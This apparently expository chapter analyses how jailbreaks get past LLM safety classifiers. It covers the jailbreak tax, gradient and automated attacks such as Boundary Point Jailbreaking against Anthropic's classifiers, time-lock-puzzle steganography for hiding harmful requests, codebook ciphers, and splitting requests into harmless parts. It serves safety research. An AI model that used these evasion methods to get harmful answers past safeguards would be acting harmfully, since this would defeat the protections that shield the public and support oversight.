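A change to an image counts as an attack only if the result stays close to the original. Without that limit, someone who wanted the classifier to output "gibbon" could submit a photograph of a gibbon. The limit also let researchers compare defences, since anyone can recompute a reported distortion, such as 3.68.

Text attackers can change the input as much as they like. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct label changes too. But a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt looks like, so any prompt might be an attack. The researchers consider the problems of language models harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers, which remain unsolved after a decade.

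Removing the limit on distance can only help the attacker, because every attack that works within the limit also works without it. The attacker still needs an answer that gives real help with the original request, but nobody has a formula for harm as they do for distance. The obvious definition, that the output is harmful text, fails because a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output but learns nothing.

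Early tests searched answers for certain phrases, and most now use a language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues list several faults in such judges. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and attackers may be able to fool them. People without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A less obvious fault is that a judge similar to the defence may miss the same harmful answers. Suppose an output classifier misses ten harmful answers out of 100, and the judge misses nine of those ten. The measured attack success rate is then 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

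One argument is that text is easier to defend, because the defender only has to prevent certain outputs and can ignore the context. Rando's team replies that the same knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of harmless questions, so it is hard to define what the defender must prevent, or to test whether it has been prevented. The lack of a limit therefore favours the attacker. There is also no exact measure of success, which weakens the evidence on both sides, because the 71% success rate of McKenzie's team and the 0.5% for Anthropic's prototype both depend on how a grader judged the answers.

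### Searching over words

An image attack can adjust a pixel slightly, but a prompt consists of tokens, and the attacker can only swap one token for another. This makes gradients much less useful. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. For a simple example, let each token be a single number $e$, and let the attacker's loss be

$$L(e)=e^2-e$$

The current token is at 0, and the only alternatives are at $-1$ and 2. Based on the slope of $-1$ at 0, moving to 2 should lower the loss by 2, but it actually raises the loss by 2. An attacker who could choose any number would choose 0.5, where the loss is lowest, but no token lies there, and the current one is already the best available.

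Rando and colleagues describe automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random. The attacker also has no exact loss for "gives a harmful answer". Searches instead use substitutes, such as the probability that the model begins by agreeing, but a model that does so can still give a useless answer.

This difficulty does not protect a small classifier whose weights the attacker has. Kumar and colleagues attacked one of their own filters, built by fine-tuning the small language model DistilBERT. On its own, the filter recognised all 120 harmful prompts in the test set. A gradient-guided search that added 12 tokens to the prompts reduced the detection rate to zero. The search targeted only the filter, so the result doesn't show how often a guarded model would still have answered. But AISI's automated attack did get harmful answers from commercial systems, without access to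 gradients.

Weak automated search also makes it harder for defenders to test their own systems. In vision, they can run a strong automated attack and treat the result as close to the worst case. The best attacks on language models often come from people, so the failure of an automated attack is only weak evidence that a safety classifier is robust. Outside researchers have trouble repeating each other's tests because companies change their models without announcing it.

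Rando's team accepts that newer models may be harder to attack on average but sees little improvement in the worst case. More recent results fit both parts of this claim, since two models withstood FAR.AI's search but AISI reportedly broke one of them. The discreteness of text gives defenders some protection, but nobody knows how much.

### An answer the attacker can use

An attacker who wants an image mislabelled has succeeded once the label changes. Someone attempting a jailbreak needs a correct and detailed answer, and a disguise that confuses the classifier may confuse the guarded model as well. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If a model's accuracy is $a_0$ on ordinary questions and $a_J$ on the same questions inside a jailbreak, the relative loss is

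$$\frac{a_0-a_J}{a_0}$$

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack, a relative loss of 56%. If every successful attack reduced accuracy that much, defenders would have a strong argument that the comparison with images fails.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) that jailbreaks cause a smaller loss of capability as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science, virology, laboratory protocols, gene cloning and biological knowledge relevant to weapons. For each jailbreak and question set, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also look for the best one.

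When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points, and still scored higher on all five collections than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get better answers from a jailbroken strong model than from a weaker model that answers freely.

The improvement came partly because many of the jailbreaks encode the question, and Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not. Performance still fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions of fact. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on the weapons-related biology questions, where reasoning before answering hardly improves the score. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a version of Opus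 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost about 40% with some of the jailbreaks. Misuse that requires long projects may therefore still be hard to carry out through a jailbreak.

These averages include many jailbreaks that would never have got past a current classifier, so the attacks that do get past matter more. Zhu and colleagues ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated attack, against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% at the highest reasoning setting. On the three models that these classifiers guard, the attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Some of the elaborate disguises got between 52% and 92% of the prompts past, but the model lost about a third of its ability.

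Zhu's team tested versions of the attack that lowered the classifier's score by different amounts, and found no relation between the size of the drop and how much the answer got worse. This is probably because the attack leaves the question itself unchanged, so the guarded model has nothing to decode. A defender therefore can't count on attacks that fool the classifier more thoroughly to spoil the answer more.

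The study covers only one family of models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones. Multiple-choice scores also make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative loss of 25%, but measured from the 25% that guessing would give, it is 36%. Despite these limits, the usefulness requirement mainly stops crude attacks, and the team advises developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release.

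### A filter weaker than the model

The image detectors of 2017 were often about as large as the networks they protected, but a safety classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded Claude Opus 4. This difference in size matters because recognising a dangerous request sometimes takes at least as much ability as answering it.

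Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that it does not. For some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The standard one asks for

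$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t} \bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes and "mod" means the remainder after division. Someone who knows only $n$ has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can first shrink the exponent to the remainder of $2^t$ after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

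Take $p=5$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, so $n=pq=55$. Squaring 2 ten times, and taking the remainder after division by 55 each time, gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The shortcut divides $2^{10}=1024$ by 40, which leaves 24, and $2^{24}$ also leaves 16 when divided by 55. The shortcut saves nothing with such small numbers, but if $t$ is a billion and $n$ has 600 digits, it replaces a billion squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

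The proof uses the puzzle to hide a request:

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and encrypts the harmful request, with the solution as the key. Without the solution, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
2. The attacker takes a small language model that writes innocent prompts. Such a model chooses each word by a random draw, and the attacker supplies the hidden bits in place of the random ones. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
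3. The guarded model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
4. A filter can also work backwards to the bits, but it does not have time to solve the puzzle. It therefore cannot distinguish these bits from the random ones behind an ordinary prompt.

Suppose the small model considers "cat" and "dog" equally likely at every step, and 0 stands for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The bits 0110 become "cat dog dog cat", and anyone with the same small model can recover the bits. Real probabilities are uneven. If a word has a probability of one quarter, a draw uses two bits, and three of the four combinations lead to some other word. A reader who sees another word can't tell which of the three occurred. Ball's team solved this by carrying the leftover choice, worth $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, into the next draws, which lets the reader recover all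 the bits.

A fast filter that blocked these prompts and passed innocent ones would distinguish the hidden bits from random ones without solving the puzzle, which the assumption rules out. The assumption is plausible because cryptographers have several candidate puzzles, including recent ones meant to withstand quantum computers.

The guarded model is the least realistic part of the theorem. The proof shows that a model with this weakness can exist by constructing one that looks for a puzzle in every prompt and obeys whatever it finds inside. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that any deployed model has this weakness. Without a tool for running code, a current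 language model would also probably make a mistake somewhere in the long chain of squarings needed to solve the puzzle.

The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model and to have no access to the model's internal workings. Anthropic's first prototype didn't meet the speed condition, because its classifiers and the guarded model were all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company's 2026 system doesn't meet the access condition, because its probe reads the guarded model's activations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover either system, but that doesn't make them secure. In tests on recorded attacks, a probe on all layers let about 1.4% succeed, and it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

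Ball's team proved a similar theorem about outputs, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan whose effects appear only later. If a competent reader can see that an answer is dangerous, an output filter is easy to build in principle. The construction also hides content behind a puzzle that takes too long for an ordinary user to solve, so that user couldn't read the content either. The theorem therefore has little relevance to a user who wants weapon instructions to read and follow.

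The team's conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is right if "safe" means a guarantee for every possible model. But an operator needs a filter for one particular model, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### Hidden meanings and harmless parts

Some limits would remain even if the classifier were as capable as the model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For example, if a harmful action is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program is harmful only if the original one finishes, and no general procedure can determine whether it will. A filter that has to judge all code by what it does therefore cannot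 always be right.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory, inputs and outputs. A filter can also avoid the problem by blocking every program it can't check, though it will then refuse a lot of harmless code. And a request for a chemical recipe doesn't involve a program. The theorem explains why malware scanners make mistakes, but it is little help in estimating how often a safety classifier will.

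Their second result does hold for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher, and that a transformed harmful text is still harmful if the user can reverse the transformation. For any harmless text, some transformation turns a harmful text into it. With the right codebook, a bread recipe could stand for instructions for a weapon. An output classifier that doesn't know which codebook the user has must therefore block everything or nothing.

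In practice the attacker doesn't know the harmful text beforehand, so they can't design a codebook that makes it look like a bread recipe. They have to use a general cipher, whose output usually looks strange enough to flag. They must also explain the cipher to the model, and an exchange classifier has access to that explanation. The team acknowledges that this proof does not apply to filters that examine input and output together. The proof is still a good argument against relying on an output classifier alone, and Anthropic's testers found the same weakness by experiment.

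A classifier that reads each conversation separately, even in full, cannot stop a user from building something harmful out of harmless parts. Glukhov's team gives the example of ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions also has honest uses, so a user could request them in separate conversations and combine them. The classifier would judge every answer correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

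Even if a system permitted only two answers, a model that followed instructions perfectly could convey any forbidden text at one bit per conversation, using one answer for 0 and the other for 1. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 conversations. The input classifier would have to allow every request, and an operator who monitors accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

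Every word in a set of weapon instructions is harmless alone, but only someone who already had the instructions could put the words in order. More realistic ways of dividing a harmful request into harmless parts also require the user to know which parts to ask for and how to assemble them. This requirement is a much smaller obstacle for a programmer who wants malware than for the non-expert that Anthropic worries about, who needs help with nearly every step of making a weapon. A non-expert could ask the model for the overall plan, but a classifier can recognise that request. The protection a classifier gives against divided requests therefore depends on how much of the dangerous knowledge is in the plan rather than the parts.

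### When the defender can move again

Unlike the designers of the 2017 detectors, a company that runs its own classifier can respond to an attack by retraining. The counterpart for image classifiers is adversarial training, which aims for

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon} J(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the altered image $x'$ with the highest loss within distance $\epsilon$, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss on average. The search is repeated as the weights change, so the network trains against the worst attack the search can find. Even with a strong search and a clear limit on the distance, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$ is only about 75%.

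Someone who retrains a safety classifier has no set limit on what an attacker can change and no strong search for attacks. Rando and colleagues note that developers instead train on attacks that have already succeeded. This teaches the classifier to block those attacks and probably close variants, but an attacker can try any other prompt. Some researchers instead search for harmful changes to a model's activations, which vary continuously, so gradients can guide the search well. However, there may be no prompt that produces those changes, and real prompts may produce others that the training never covered.

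The operator does have an advantage that a static test leaves out. Suppose attackers need an average of $A$ days to find a new attack after each update, and the operator needs $D$ days to notice it and retrain. A working attack then exists for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{D}{A+D}$$

If $A$ is 20 and $D$ is 5, the share is 20%. If attackers use the same attack quietly and the operator takes 60 days to notice, it rises to 75%. Fast retraining therefore helps little without a way to discover attacks. Retraining also can't remove an answer that someone has already saved, and an open classifier may stay in use for years after its developer has released a better version.

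The closest evidence from a commercial system comes from Cunningham and colleagues' redesign, which followed testers' success in breaking the older classifiers. Testers then found fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per query, though the counts were small. The time taken by each successful attack rose less clearly. The five high-risk attacks on the cascade took an average of 33 hours and the only one on the final system took 30, compared with an average of 27 for the universal jailbreaks on the oldest design. These figures exclude the time testers spent without success, so they don't contradict the fall in vulnerabilities per query. They do suggest that skilled attackers could still find a new weakness within a working week.

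Zhu's team also used AISI's attack successfully against the latest classifier, about three months after AISI published the attack. It is unclear whether Anthropic had retrained that classifier on earlier results of the attack. If operators notice attacks quickly, retraining gives them more protection than detector designers had in 2017. But experience with adversarial training in vision gives little reason to expect that the attacks will run out.

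### What a certified filter proves

A certified filter avoids this race for a limited class of attacks. For erase-and-check, which also runs its filter on shortened versions of a prompt, Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee as an inequality. Let $P$ be a harmful prompt drawn from some collection, and let $\alpha$ be any text that an attacker adds at the end, no longer than the $d$ tokens that the method can erase. With 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe",

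$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big]$$

The team can measure how often the filter recognises plain harmful prompts without running any attack. No text added within the limit can push the detection rate below that figure, even if it comes from an attack nobody has thought of yet. The DistilBERT filter that 12 added tokens had completely defeated has a certified detection rate of 100% on the same 120 prompts, though with a sample of that size the true miss rate could still be about 2%.

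With the DistilBERT filter, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for an unbroken block of up to 30 added tokens, but 4.6 seconds for up to four scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. The team also tested faster versions without a guarantee. One checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught over 90% of the attacks. But these attacks had been optimized against the filter alone and were not adapted to the faster versions.

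The certificate doesn't cover the model's answers, requests that the filter misses, or requests that the attacker rewords, translates, encodes or divides among several conversations. It could stop an attack that adds text but leaves the question unchanged, as AISI's does, provided the added text is no longer than $d$ tokens. An attacker could respond by adding more text or by disguising the question. A disguise may make the answer worse, but Zhu and colleagues found that this loss gets smaller with each stronger model.
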